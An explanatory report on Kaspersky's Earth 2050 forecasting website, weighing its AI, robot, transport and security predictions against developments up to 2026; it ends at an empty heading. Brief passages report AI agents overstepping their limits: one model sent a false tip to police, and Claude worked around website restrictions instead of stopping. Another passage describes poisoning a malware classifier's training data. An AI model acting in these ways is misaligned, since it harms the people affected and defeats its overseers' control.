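# Earth 2050: Kaspersky's collection of predictions about the future and what it said about AI

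## What Earth 2050 is and how it began

Earth 2050 is a website on which the Russian cybersecurity company Kaspersky collects predictions about life in 2030, 2040 and 2050. Futurologists, scientists, science fiction writers, Kaspersky researchers and members of the public write the predictions, and artists draw many of the places in them. Kaspersky opened the site, 2050.earth, in February 2017 to mark the company's twentieth anniversary, and was still publishing there in 2026. The predictions cover climate, food, medicine, clothing and transport as well as artificial intelligence and robots.

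Kaspersky, called Kaspersky Lab when the project began, is a Moscow-based company founded in 1997 that sells software to protect computers and networks against viruses, spying and other attacks. Eugene Kaspersky was one of its founders and a leading shareholder, according to The Moscow Times (2017). In the American version of its launch announcement, Kaspersky (2017) reported more than 400 million users and 270,000 corporate clients. In July 2017, Bloomberg reported that the company cooperated with Russian intelligence, which the company denied. The US government ordered federal agencies to remove Kaspersky products in 2017 and banned their sale to American customers in 2024 on national security grounds, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Department Prohibits Russian Kaspersky Software for U.S. Customers* (2024).

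### Futurology and forecasting

Futurology is the practice of describing possible futures, usually in words and pictures and without stated probabilities. Kaspersky's *Earth-2050* (2017), a launch-week blog post, contrasted the average citizen, who might think a month or a year ahead, with futurologists, who think decades and centuries ahead. In a related practice called speculative design, a term popularised by Anthony Dunne and Fiona Raby, designers invent an object or a scene from the future to start a debate about where a technology might lead, rather than to sell anything. OODA Loop's *Speculative Design* (November 2022), by Daniel Pereira, research director at the analysis firm OODA, classed Earth 2050 as speculative design. New Atlas' *Our favorite weird futuristic visions from Kaspersky's 2050.earth*, a technology magazine's review from the project's first year, called it an "esoteric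 collaborative art project".

A contribution by the American science fiction writer David Brin, which OODA Loop reprinted, shows what the predictions are like. Brin sets it in Rabat, Morocco. In 2030 the world's reserves of phosphate for fertiliser are running out and famine is close. Morocco has the largest deposits, so it becomes one of the richest countries, and more than a million technical experts move there from Europe. In 2040 a consortium builds an underwater town of 476 people to look for phosphate on the ocean floor. Ocean mining proves expensive and ecologically risky, and the search moves to asteroids, where workers complete a base in 2049. On 22 April 2050 the UN General Assembly resolves that damaging mining on Earth should end within a decade.

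Brin gives dates and numbers throughout the story but no probabilities. The story has at least five steps, and each depends on the one before. If five steps each had an 80% chance of happening once the earlier ones had happened, the chance of all five would be about 33%. Adding detail makes a scenario more vivid but less likely. This isn't a flaw in futurology, since Brin wants readers to think about dependence on a scarce mineral, but it makes the story unsuitable as an estimate of what will happen.

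A scorable forecast is a claim with a date, a probability and a test that will show whether it came true. In *Will there be more than 13 people off of planet Earth*, a question on the forecasting website Metaculus, 457 forecasters put the chance at 95% that more than 13 people would be away from the planet on 31 December 2050. Someone can check this forecast by counting the people off Earth that day. Enough forecasts of this kind would show whether events rated at 95% happen about 95% of the time.

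Some predictions on Earth 2050 come closer to this standard than Brin's. One is that global warming will triple the number of hot days in Moscow by the middle of the century. As The Moscow Times reported it, the prediction has a quantity and a rough date, but no definition of a hot day, base year or probability. The newspaper also described a prediction that ground-level parking spaces would disappear from Moscow's streets within ten years. That one needs little more than a probability and a rule for how many remaining spaces would refute it.

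### The 2015 forecast for 2045

In January 2015, two years before the site opened, Kaspersky published predictions about the distant future in *Robots Replacing People, Robots Serving People*. About 30 years had passed since the personal computer came into regular use, and the company's experts marked the anniversary by looking about 30 years ahead.

The experts expected a world of billions of people and billions of robots, with the robots doing almost all of the heavy, routine labour. People would work on improving the robots' software, and companies would write programs for robots much as they now write apps for phones. Surgeons would routinely fit electronically controlled artificial organs, and tiny robots would deliver drugs inside the body. Homes would order their own food and supplies, so residents would only have to watch their bank balance. Personal computers would survive mainly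 in museums. In their place, for example, a company's server would do the financial analysis that an accountant now does at a desk.

The boldest prediction, "Hyper Intelligence", was that each person would have a digital alter ego. Together these would form a single global infrastructure that could regulate itself and help manage life on the planet, including by distributing resources and preventing armed conflict. The experts compared its workings to Tor, a volunteer-run network that anonymizes internet traffic, and imagined that the most active and effective users would earn moderator rights. They did not explain how the system would gain authority over states and armies.

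Kaspersky also expected "New Luddites", named after the English textile workers who broke machines in the early nineteenth century, to oppose smart homes, automated lifestyles and robots. They would refuse to use robots for certain kinds of work and have no digital identity.

Alexander Gostev, then the company's chief security expert, cautioned that the speed of change in information technology made it difficult to say precisely where the world would be in a few decades. But he was sure that criminals would try to exploit every advance. The company was therefore much more definite about crime, which it dealt with every day, than about labour, medicine and world government. Most of what later appeared on Earth 2050 likewise describes a technology that makes life easier and a criminal or an advertiser who finds a use for it.

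### The launch

Kaspersky presented Earth 2050 at the end of February 2017, in a panel discussion at Mobile World Congress, the mobile phone industry's trade fair in Barcelona. The first contributors included the British futurologist Ian Pearson and researchers from the company's Global Research and Analysis Team (GReAT). In the launch post, the company said that many of its earlier forecasts "came to pass", but did not say how many.

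The stated purpose was to work out what will need protecting. Kaspersky (2017), the international version of the announcement, gave three example questions. How will people handle privacy if their whole lives are digital? Who will protect the data if devices sit inside the body and the data sit in the cloud? And what happens to the security industry if there are no more "endpoints", the industry's term for the laptops, phones and other devices that run protective software? The last question mattered commercially, because endpoint protection was a leading part of what Kaspersky sold. According to the site's welcome text, which appears in The Index Project's *Earth 2050*, a listing by a design organisation, a company that wants to make the world safer needs "a mental picture" of how people will live in 20 or 30 years and which threats they will face.

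The announcement was ambiguous about how seriously to take the predictions. The company wanted "a realistic view of the not-so-distant future", and Andrey Lavrentyev, the head of its technology research department, was confident that every forecast on the site "could become a reality in just a couple of decades". But he also asked visitors to send in their "craziest ideas". The word "could" makes the two compatible, but it also makes his claim impossible to refute, whatever happens in 2040 or 2050.

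The advertising agency POSSIBLE Moscow built the site. Marat Arutyunov, its creator at the agency, explained the idea in LBB's *Earth 2050 Project Invites Dreamers, Innovators and Designers* (2017), an article in the advertising trade press. He observed that scientists and futurologists were describing the future in one set of places, while designers and illustrators were uploading pictures of it to portfolio sites such as Behance. Earth 2050 would bring the words and pictures together. The agency may have intended the site to be short-lived, since Ads of Brands' *Kaspersky* (2017), a page in a catalogue of advertising campaigns, includes the line "Earth 2050 is active for a year."

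The site opened with over 200 predictions for 80 places. It also had 12 panoramas, 360-degree pictures of future cities that visitors can also view through a virtual reality headset. *Information technology and society* (2017), in which Russia's state-run Presidential Library announced the project, describes the 80 places as "cities and territories", including a spaceport. On average, each place had roughly two and a half predictions, spread over three dates, so coverage of most places was thin.

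### How a visitor uses it

Visitors first see a rotating globe. According to the agency's award entry on Love the Work (2017), the original design divided the globe's surface into hexagons, and the forecasts covered almost every area of life, including robotics and ecology. Visitors can switch the whole map between 2030, 2040 and 2050 to compare one place at different dates. A prediction can concern a city, a country or the entire world.

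By November 2022, when OODA Loop reproduced the site's instructions, white circles marked places with text-only predictions, and yellow circles marked places where the text had illustrations. Circles within the panoramas opened more predictions and images. Because the globe is demanding to run, phones and tablets loaded a simpler page called the Feed, which listed the same material. The Feed also suited visitors who wanted to read about one topic regardless of place.

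Visitors can comment on a prediction and vote for or against it, but it is less clear what a vote measures. In *Think you know what Dubai, Moscow and New York will look like* (2017), Kaspersky expected ratings to help people see which predictions "might be more realistic than others". In the same announcement, Vladislav Biryukov, the company's head of consumer social media, wanted to learn what users considered "a positive and realistic vision of the future". Someone who thinks mass surveillance is both likely and dreadful has no obvious way to vote, and the total number of likes doesn't show whether people expect a prediction to come true or want it to.

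Anyone may also propose a prediction. In 2017, visitors did this through a feedback form. Under the later instructions, they log in, pick a place and a year, and write and post the prediction, which appears once moderators approve it. The site's FAQ said that only ideas that "pass our editorial filter" get published, because "only high-quality content" belongs on the site, but it did not define quality.

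The company's founder, Eugene Kaspersky, described the project as more open than this. In *Earth 2050*, a June 2019 post on his blog, he called it a "totally open" crowdsourcing platform where anybody, "be they a minister or a street sweeper", could share a vision of the future. He did not mention the review, which the company had announced at the launch and still applied in 2022. Anyone could submit, but the company's editors decided what to publish.

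Kaspersky argued that the project's openness made its predictions more accurate as a whole. One person's attempt to predict the future will probably miss, he said, but the predictions of many people add up to something much more accurate, even if each is sketchy or contradicts the others. He compared this to machine learning, in which a computer system improves at a task from data instead of following hand-written rules.

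The first half of the argument is partly true. An average of many guesses often beats most of the individual guesses if everybody estimates the same quantity and some guess too high while others guess too low. But contributors to Earth 2050 predict different things. If Brin is wrong about phosphate in Morocco, a description of climate-controlled domes in Moscow will not correct the mistake. Editors who select for quality may also favour predictions that make good reading. The comparison with machine learning is weaker still, because a machine learning system learns to predict by comparing its guesses with known outcomes. The earliest date on Earth 2050 is 2030, so the outcomes of its predictions are not yet known.

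### Growth to 2019

Kaspersky (2017) announced the first large update in the United States on 22 November 2017 and in Britain five days later. The company had at first relied on material from researchers, and it now made uploading simpler to draw in the public. It added topic tags for searching, a page called Art for all the pictures, and buttons for sharing single predictions or an author's profile on social media. It also presented ratings as a new feature, although visitors had been able to like and dislike predictions since the launch. New panoramas showed Dubai, New York and Moscow, although The Moscow Times had already described a three-dimensional Moscow on the site in August. Biryukov conceded that long-range prediction was hard, "like forecasting the weather one year ahead", but hoped that trying might still help people avoid some global problems.

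In January 2019 Kaspersky (2019) announced more contributors, including Martin Rees, Britain's Astronomer Royal. By then the project's stated aim had widened beyond security to identifying global challenges for humanity and possible solutions.

In June 2019, Eugene Kaspersky said the collection had nearly 400 predictions from almost seven dozen contributors, along with five dozen pictures of cities. It had about doubled in 28 months, growing by about seven predictions a month. The number of contributors was small for a platform that was open to anyone and, by the company's own count, had drawn a million page views in its first nine months. Contributors averaged almost five predictions each, and many of the predictions came from Kaspersky's staff, so the site was in practice closer to an edited anthology than a crowdsourced collection. Eugene Kaspersky promised a redesign that summer to make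 the site clearer and more interesting to use.

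## The first predictions about AI and robots, 2017

Kaspersky introduced Earth 2050 in a launch post on 1 March 2017 with a story about one day in 2050 in the life of Tomás, a young doctor in Barcelona. Rawlins (2017) retold the story in *A glimpse into what could be in 2050* for the South African technology site ITWeb, explaining that it combined elements of Earth 2050's predictions.

### A doctor's day in 2050

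Tomás has a brain implant that teaches him languages while he sleeps. He chose the free course, so the implant also plays him four advertisements overnight, and he wakes with a strong desire to drive to a new bakery. At the office he meets Tomás-2, a virtual assistant that has already signed a few papers for the staff office and checked that the medical robots have everything under control. His first new patient, Herr Müller, is in Munich. A medical robot in Müller's home has tested his blood and sent Tomás the results, and the two men talk through smart contact lenses. On his way home Tomás sends a wake-up command to his girlfriend Tina, a humanoid robot, who greets him with a kiss.

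Kaspersky made three predictions about AI in the story: software would do a doctor's paperwork, robots would watch and test patients, and a robot would be convincing enough to live with as a partner. The implant is brain technology, but Stefan Tanase, a GReAT researcher, saw an AI risk there too. "Letting artificial intelligence influence us opens up a lot of security problems," he told Rawlins.

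The version on ITWeb is bolder. The doctor, now called Thomas, rides to work in a shared self-driving car, and a robot "clone" has worked the night shift for him. A hospital night shift requires a machine with hands, unlike signing papers, which software can do.

### The assistant

Of these predictions, Tomás-2 has come closest to being true. By 2026, companies were using AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks without a person directing each step. The clearest examples come from programming. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026), Jarred Sumner described how one engineer supervised Anthropic's model Claude while it moved a project of about 535,000 lines of code from one programming language to another. The job took 11 days and was much harder than filling in forms for a staff office.

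Tomás only finds out afterwards which forms his assistant, Tomás-2, has signed, and Kaspersky did not explain who would be responsible for a mistake. Real agents do make such mistakes. In July 2026 Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller Anthropic model, sent a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website, as Fortune reported in *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (October 2026). Agents could act on people's behalf more than 20 years before the date of the story, but they are still only partly as reliable as Tomás assumes.

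### Ian Pearson and the 85% claim

Kaspersky asked Ian Pearson, the British futurologist who helped with the project, what he thought of the story. According to the World Academy of Art and Science's *Pearson, Ian*, he graduated in maths and physics, was the full-time futurologist of the telecommunications company BT from 1991 to 2007, and then ran Futurizon, a small futures institute. Journalists often treated him as unusually accurate. Business Insider's *17 ways technology will change our lives by 2050*, for example, called him "a futurist with an 85% accuracy record" but did not name anyone who had measured it.

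The figure seems to come from Pearson himself. In *The Future is 30 Years Away*, Pearson (2010) wrote that an experienced futurologist could get 85–90% of the picture "about right" ten years ahead. The estimate was for areas driven by basic technological progress, and he gave no list of predictions or rule for what counts as "about right". He made an exception for robots and AI, observing that engineers still had not built the machines people imagined in the 1960s and that some were at least 20 years away. Even if the 85% were correct, it would not cover Earth 2050's predictions about AI, since the earliest date on the site was 13 years off when it opened.

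A published count of correct predictions would be better evidence, but only if someone other than the forecaster did the scoring. Admirers of the American inventor Ray Kurzweil count 115 of his 147 predictions as correct and another 12 as "essentially correct", or 86% in total. The writer Dan Luu says the result was 7% when someone other than Kurzweil scored his predictions.

Some of Pearson's own forecasts are old enough to check. Neild and Pearson (2005), in *2005 BT Technology Timeline*, gave a range of years for each of several hundred developments, including these:

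| Forecast | Expected | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| World population reaches 7 billion | 2008–2012 | Happened in 2011 |
| 95% of people cannot tell AI chatbots from humans | 2006–2010 | Did not happen in time |
| People start to notice AI as a cause of redundancy | 2013–2017 | Broadly right: economists were debating it by 2017 |
| Machines write most software | 2013–2017 | Did not happen in time |
| AI teachers get better results than most human teachers | 2013–2017 | Did not happen in time |
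| Androids make up 10% of the population | 2016–2020 | Did not happen |
| An AI becomes a member of parliament | 2016–2020 | Did not happen |

Seven entries out of hundreds are too few to calculate an accuracy rate, but they are consistent with Pearson's admission that AI was an exception. The prediction that machines would write software was a good one, but its date was about a decade too early. The prediction about androids was wrong. Neild and Pearson hedged with the caveat "We are just saying they are possible", and the word "could" serves the same purpose in Kaspersky's launch announcement.

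Pearson was less guarded in interviews. In 2016 he told Business Insider that by 2025 people would laugh at anyone who still had a smartphone. This forecast, which did not concern robots or AI, was within his ten-year horizon and was wrong.

### Medical robots and human carers

Pearson was sure that hospitals would not have robot attendants. He thought a neural network, a program that learns from examples, could replace a consulting doctor, but that a robot would struggle to give patients the emotional support that attendants provide. Attendants might therefore be in greater demand than doctors in future. Kaspersky's story reversed these roles, with Tomás consulting while robots watched the patients.

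He had held a similar view for over a decade. In Travolution's *Profile*, an interview from his years at BT, he predicted a "care economy" by 2015. Machines more intelligent than people would do both manual and desk work, leaving people with jobs that need human contact, such as teaching children, hairdressing and physiotherapy. In 2015, however, most desk workers were still doing desk work.

General-purpose AI models can now control robots, though not reliably. *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (Artificial Analysis, November 2026) tested such models on ten tasks with a simulated humanoid. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Google DeepMind, November 2026) reported a higher success rate, 96%, on a narrower job, in which a humanoid robot picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines.

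Neither robot worked with patients. A failure rate of one in 25 may be acceptable when handling car parts, but not when putting a needle in a patient's arm. The medical robots in the story therefore remain a prediction. The main obstacle so far seems to be physical, whereas Pearson's objection was about feelings.

### Robot partners

Software has done better with feelings than Pearson expected. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (404 Media, November 2026) reported on a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. A third had used AI as a companion, and 68% had asked it for advice. Many people evidently look to a machine for some of what Pearson thought only a human attendant could give. It is less clear whether this helps them. Those who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness, but a survey like this cannot show whether AI makes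 people lonely or lonely people turn to AI.

Conversation like Tina's now exists, but no robot has a body that someone could easily mistake for human. Pearson told Business Insider that people might start using robots for companionship and housework from 2030.

Other contributors to the site went further. New Atlas reported that one expected the global birth rate to plummet because robots would be so much easier to live with than people, and another expected the nuclear family to disappear. The Gallup survey did not ask about births or marriages, but about 93% of the young people had at least one strong in-person friendship, so AI companions have not replaced human company for most of them.

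### Robots with emotions

Despite his doubts about robot carers, Pearson was sure that robots with emotions would arrive around 2030. According to Kaspersky, he thought their emotions would most probably be superhuman and that people would struggle to understand them.

The two claims don't contradict each other, but it is hard to believe both. Having emotions is different from responding well to someone else's, so a robot could feel something no human would recognise and still be useless to a frightened patient. But Tomás lives in 2050, so engineers who had built superhuman emotions by 2030 would have to spend the next 20 years failing to build a robot that can comfort people. Comforting people looks like the easier task because, as AI companions suggest, a machine may not need to feel anything to do it. Pearson would have had a stronger case if he had argued that patients value comfort because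 it comes from a person, since that would hold however capable robots became.

Pearson had been predicting machines with feelings for years. In 2005 he expected conscious computers with superhuman intelligence, and even emotions, by 2020, according to Engadget's *Pearson sees downloaded brains in our future* (2005). His example was an aircraft computer that is more afraid of crashing than the passengers are. "Consciousness is just another sense, effectively," he argued, in a remark quoted in *Forward 150*, Elon University's timeline of old predictions. In 2016, outside the Kaspersky project, he told Business Insider that computers could become conscious by 2025 or even 2020, and that a Google DeepMind computer might be both conscious and superhuman by 2020. "That could be the beginning of the end, really," he added. When he spoke to Kaspersky in 2017, he expected emotional machines in about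 13 years, compared with 15 years in his 2005 prediction.

Scientists have no agreed test for whether a machine is conscious or feels anything, and a chatbot that writes "I am afraid" may only be repeating what people write. Until such a test exists, nobody can show whether Pearson was right about 2020, 2025 or 2030.

In one of his contributions to Earth 2050, robots picket a city centre with slogans in binary code, and a legal code protects the rights of intelligent robots. This prediction is easier to check, because anyone can look up whether a country has such a law without knowing what robots feel. Kaspersky included the scene in a later selection, *What will the future of work be like by 2050?*

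### Driverless cars

On the site, Kaspersky's *The era of driverless cars* gives a prediction by the futurist Thomas Frey that robots will replace human drivers by 2030. The page has no date, but in March 2017 Rawlins listed an era of cars without drivers among the site's predictions. Frey expected driverless cars to solve the problems of road safety and traffic management. Taxi drivers, truck drivers and couriers would lose their jobs. So would traffic police and medical workers, because there would be fewer accidents. After dropping off its passengers, a car would find a parking space away from the centre by itself, and its owner could program it to choose the cheapest.

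According to The Moscow Times, another prediction on the site was that by 2040 driverless vehicles would dominate Moscow's streets and traffic jams would be gone. This is ten years later than Frey's date, so the two predictions conflict unless Moscow was expected to lag behind everywhere else.

Kaspersky itself was interested in what the predicted technology would mean for criminals. *Initiative looks into the tech future* (Malinga, 2017) reported that Andrey Lavrentyev, of the company's technology research department, named driverless cars among the inventions that would bring them "a whole new world of opportunity". Several contributors imagined a new kind of blackmail. In New Atlas's example, an anonymous voice in a moving car tells the passenger to pay 10,000 or be driven into a tree.

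Driverless taxis are now an ordinary service in some American cities. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, gives more than half a million rides a week, according to *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (Fortune, November 2026). In Waymo's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles, its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers.

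But on 11 November California barred Waymo from freeways after several cars entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. California acted because of how the cars drove, and no hacker was involved. Waymo paused its driverless freeway rides across the country but kept its cars running on city streets. By the end of November it had issued two safety recalls, one of them still without a fix, as Carscoops (November 2026) reported in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*.

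Frey's prediction has partly come true, but driverless cars look very unlikely to replace human drivers by 2030. His point about hospitals needing fewer medical workers depends on driverless cars being both safer than people and very common. Waymo's figures are evidence that they are safer, but half a million rides a week is far too few for them to be very common.

### Teaching

In the site's early vision of education, as New Atlas described it, school buildings have gone, and children sit wherever they like while a hologram of their teacher appears in front of them. Pupils draw moustaches on the hologram and hack the system so that they seem attentive when they have gone fishing. The teacher is apparently a human at the other end of the link, so the prediction is about remote schooling rather than automated teaching. Much of it came true in 2020, when the pandemic closed schools and lessons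 moved to video calls instead of holograms.

Tomás's language course is closer to automated teaching, since an implant gives him sixty new words in a night with no teacher at all. Nothing like it exists. AI tutors that pupils use while awake do exist, and three randomised trials reported in 2026 gave different results:

- In Sierra Leone, eight weeks of teacher-led lessons with Google's Gemini tutor raised maths scores by 0.26 standard deviations, more than pupils there typically gain in a year. Stronger students gained the most, according to Google DeepMind (June 2026), in *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone...*.
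- In 18 middle schools in Tennessee, the learning platform Khan Academy with an AI tutor produced small gains, much like those it produces without one. Oreopoulos and Low (August 2026), in *One Click Away*, found that students seldom used the tutor.
- At an American university, access to an AI tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations among sections of the same course, as Liu and colleagues (October 2026) found in *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring...*.

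How a school uses the tutor may matter as much as the software, since the best result came from teacher-led lessons. In all three trials, pupils used the tutor in addition to ordinary teaching, so the trials cannot test Neild and Pearson's forecast that AI teachers would outperform most human ones. Testing it would require a trial in which some pupils had only the AI and others only a teacher.

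## Later predictions: hacked robots, AI defences and digital pets, 2018 to 2026

Besides Martin Rees, the contributors Kaspersky announced in January 2019 were the investor Steven Hoffman, the human rights campaigner Peter Tatchell and two of the company's employees, the security researcher Dmitry Galov and the malware analyst Alexey Malanov. Most of the new themes concerned politics, food, fuel or genetics. The themes about machines were mistakes by AI systems and the hacking of brain implants.

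In June, Eugene Kaspersky also named the architect and engineer Carlo Ratti, the writer James Kunstler and the blogger Isaac Arthur. In the version of the post on Kaspersky's company blog, Rees's and Hoffman's names both link to the same prediction, about plugging extra memory directly into the brain, so one link may be a mistake. Rees (2019) told the House of Lords in *On the Future* that scientists are "rotten forecasters", a month after Kaspersky announced him.

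### Mistakes by learning systems

Kaspersky's announcement mentioned the "potential impact of mistakes" by advanced machine-learning systems, but did not describe the prediction or name its author. Kaspersky's *Machine learning* (2018), a blog post published five months earlier, had explained how such mistakes happen.

One of its examples was a program that ranked patients by how urgently they needed help. Doctors knew that pneumonia patients with asthma were in danger and always treated them urgently, so these patients died less often than those without asthma. Because the records showed this lower death rate, the program gave them a low priority. A hospital that followed the program's advice would have withdrawn the care that was keeping them alive.

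In another example, a crime-prevention program in California recommended sending more police to African-American neighbourhoods because of their recorded crime rates. With more officers nearby, residents reported more crime and officers filed more reports, so the recorded rate rose and the program recommended sending even more police. This mistake is harder to notice than the hospital's, because following the program's advice produces data that seem to confirm it.

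The post assumed that each system would do one job, such as recognising images or driving a car. Surveyed experts expected a machine that could think and learn new things to arrive in about 45 years, which Kaspersky took to mean "someday". By 2026 general-purpose models were doing many kinds of work, and their mistakes included actions that nobody had asked for. Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, usually by working around a restriction instead of stopping. Kaspersky chose an important theme, but its prediction could hardly turn out wrong because it stated no harm or date.

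### Hacked memories

Galov predicted that by 2050 most children would have memory implants that let them learn very fast and remember everything. Doctors would easily repair brain injuries and quickly cure depression. Criminals would steal memories, delete them, or lock them until the victim paid a ransom, much as they now do with files. They could also plant or erase memories of political events in whole groups of people, and build "human botnets". A botnet is a network of computers that a criminal controls without their owners' knowledge, but Galov's would consist of people's brains.

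He called memory implants a "natural progression" from the deep brain stimulators of 2018, which send electrical pulses into the brain to treat conditions such as Parkinson's disease. This is a much bigger step than he suggested. A stimulator changes the activity of a brain region. To plant a memory of a particular event, an engineer would have to know how the brain stores that event and be able to write it there. No implant on sale can do this. However, a criminal who could switch off a patient's stimulator could demand a ransom without altering any memories.

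In Galov's story, the attacks are possible only because doctors, security experts and policy makers failed to work together on security in the late 2010s. This makes it a warning as well as a prediction. The advice is reasonable, but the forecast is poor because Galov can say he was right if the attacks happen, or that his warning worked if implant makers heed it and the attacks never happen.

### Household robots

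*Predictions for Earth 2050* (2023), an article in Kaspersky's magazine *Secure Futures*, collected five security predictions from the site. The page is dated September 2023, but its pictures are in folders from September and October 2019, so the article probably first appeared then. Some of the predictions may be older. In the lightest one, a criminal threatens to make a man's programmable clothes transparent at a business meeting unless he pays ten bitcoins.

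Vitaly Kamluk, a director at GReAT, predicted robot servants that would cook, wash clothes and clean the home. A central computer system would do much of the processing, and human support staff would take over remotely in difficult situations. Kamluk expected criminals to hack the robots to blackmail their owners. He also expected attacks by labour rights activists. He did not explain their motive, but they would presumably want to stop robots from taking people's jobs. The robots' cameras, microphones and sensors would also let an intruder spy on the household.

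Kamluk was most convincing on how the attacks would work. Attackers would compromise the manufacturer's systems and plant malicious code in many robots at once, rather than breaking into one home at a time. The central computer and the support staff need access to every robot, and anyone who takes over that access can use it too.

One expert quoted in Imagining the Digital Future's *Synthetic agents synthetes will be mass produced and create a privacy nightmare* warned that the AI companies that make home robots could store whatever the robots see and hear and train on it, whereas Kamluk considered only outsiders.

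Home robots are beginning to reach customers. According to Stuff, the robotics company 1X has opened orders for NEO, a humanoid that it wants owners to be able to instruct by talking to it. A robot needs cameras even to water the plants, so the first clumsy models will create a risk of spying long before a robot can do all the housework Kamluk described.

### The unmanned mine

Andrey Nikishin, formerly Kaspersky's Future Technologies Project Director, imagined a mine with no people in it. One robot extracts the rock, another cleans it, another guards the perimeter and another delivers the purified ore to customers. A hacker reprograms some of the robots to divert a small amount of platinum ore, and hacks the guard robots so that they do not detect the theft.

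A tonne of platinum ore usually contains only a few grams of the metal, so a thief taking small amounts would have to steal it after the cleaning stage to make much money. Someone with that much control over the mine could probably earn more by shutting it down and demanding a ransom. But Nikishin's guards do illustrate a real weakness, because guards add little protection if an intruder can reach them through the same system as the diggers.

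Mine automation is well advanced, though Nikishin's mine is much closer to reality in some places than in others. Resolute Mining said in 2018 that machines would run the whole of Syama, its gold mine in Mali, according to Mining Magazine's *21st century robotics*. At Anglo American's Quellaveco copper mine in Peru, the trucks and the processing plant are automated, and the company's chief executive said that "by and large, we drive the mine by computer", Daily Maverick reported. But the South African company Harmony can still have thousands of miners underground at once.

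Edney Souza, a Brazilian teacher and entrepreneur, expected robots and AI to take over repetitive work. In Kaspersky's *Future tech*, he also predicted that knowing programming logic would be as important as knowing English and mathematics. That prediction looks less certain now that AI agents write so much software, although people still need to judge whether it does what they want.

### Eugene Kaspersky's digital intuition

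Eugene Kaspersky's own prediction was on the site by June 2019. The fuller Italian text in LineaEDP's *Quale sarà il futuro della cybersecurity* shows that he wrote it as a blog post from 2050. In the post, digital systems have become the basis of civilisation, and cyberattacks endanger only "outliers" who reject modern security standards. He called this protection cyber-immunity, his company's name for systems designed so that most attacks cannot harm them. It depends partly on "digital intuition", an AI's imagined ability to decide correctly when it has too little data for a reasoned choice.

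His argument has four steps:

1. The number and complexity of linked learning systems pass a threshold.
2. Their combined decisions become better than anyone can explain.
3. These decisions are right even when the data are insufficient for a reasoned choice.
4. Security can therefore rest on them, because they respond instantly and correctly to attacks that nobody has seen before.

Combining systems can help. If several models each classify 70% of files correctly and their mistakes are independent, a majority vote of three is right about 78% of the time, and a vote of 11 about 92% of the time. The improvement is gradual, with no threshold, and it depends on the models making different mistakes. Attackers will look for files that fool every model, and if one file in ten does, adding more models can never raise accuracy above 90%.

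The prediction that AI would make decisions people cannot explain has held up best. Large AI models now do work that their developers cannot fully explain, and they have become much more capable as they have grown. But a decision that is hard to explain is not necessarily a good one. The hospital program in Kaspersky's 2018 post could have been just as hard to explain and still have endangered patients.

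Eugene Kaspersky compared digital intuition to the result of a quantum computer's calculations. The comparison weakens his case, because if a quantum computer finds the factors of a large number, anyone can check the answer by multiplying them, while his digital intuition comes with no such check.

A security system sometimes has to decide without enough data. An unfamiliar program that starts encrypting every file on a computer could be a backup tool or ransomware, which locks files until the victim pays. If the available data are identical in both cases, the system must give the same answer in both, and will be wrong in one. Experience can improve the odds. If 95 of the last 100 such programs were ransomware, blocking the next one is sensible, though it could still be a backup tool.

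Good guesses are valuable. Eugene Kaspersky said that his company's products caught NotPetya, a destructive malware outbreak in 2017, without an update. But one success does not show how often the products fail. In a 2025 speech reported by Deccan Herald (2025), he said that up to half a million new malicious programs appear each day. At that rate, a defence that caught 99.9% of them would still miss 500 a day.

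People often trust things they don't understand if their record is good enough, as patients do with medicines. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) describes how computer scientists have traditionally predicted a system's short-term behaviour from statistics such as the time between bugs. A company could keep the same kind of record for an AI defence.

Attackers change their methods in response to the defence. Ceschin, Botacin and colleagues warned in *Machine Learning (In) Security* that machine learning in security is very hard to evaluate. One reason is "concept drift", in which the data a system handles in use diverge from the data it was trained on. A drug's record remains useful because diseases, unlike attackers, do not deliberately adapt to what is used against them.

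Eugene Kaspersky himself compared digital security to medicine. In his 2050, vaccines have ended the old epidemics but resistant new diseases have replaced them, while machines have done much better because the designers of digital immunity prepared in advance. It seems more likely that machines would do worse than people, because criminals can study a defence before they attack it, whereas germs mutate by chance.

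His company's researchers were more cautious. The 2018 post described how a hacker could send a lab malicious files that closely resemble clean ones, gradually degrading the model that tells them apart. It said human experts always monitored the company's machine-learning systems for that reason. *AI under Attack*, a Kaspersky paper by Chistyakov and Andreev, also criticised rival firms for declaring traditional antivirus software dead and promoting "AI antivirus" in its place, a claim that test results hardly supported.

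### Proof instead of intuition

People can also rely on an AI that nobody fully understands by having it produce something they can check. One example is a machine-checked proof, in which a program verifies every logical step. In *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026), Anthropic reported that Claude had written such proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries, in some cases after fixing bugs it found. This kind of work used to be very slow. Experts needed 20 person-years to verify seL4, the core of an operating system.

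Nobody has to understand how Claude found a proof, because the checker rejects it if any step is wrong. A proof also covers attacks that nobody has thought of, as long as they fall within what it proves. Eugene Kaspersky wanted digital intuition to cover such unforeseen attacks too.

But a proof covers only the property that someone has stated. One of the results is that test programs built from a library for RISC-V chips cannot crash with a memory error, provided they do one thing at a time and their inputs stay within a set size. That does not protect against a stolen password or an employee who believes a fake phone call. A proof also cannot easily replace a malware detector, because "malicious" has no precise mathematical definition. Proofs can make software harder to attack, but companies will still need to make uncertain judgements about threats that proofs do not cover.

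By 2025 Eugene Kaspersky was explaining cyber-immunity as an architecture that tightly limits what each application may do. In the speech that Deccan Herald reported, he called for this new architecture and showed a prototype device that could make calls, send messages and do little else. This is safer because a hacked application can do less damage, whether or not an AI has recognised the attack. It is a more convincing basis for security than digital intuition, although people lose functions they want.

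Kaspersky also has a commercial interest in the prediction. Its chief executive predicts that only outliers will reject digital immunity, and the company advertises "Cyber Immune solutions", a product category that it named and sells.

### Quantum computers and encryption

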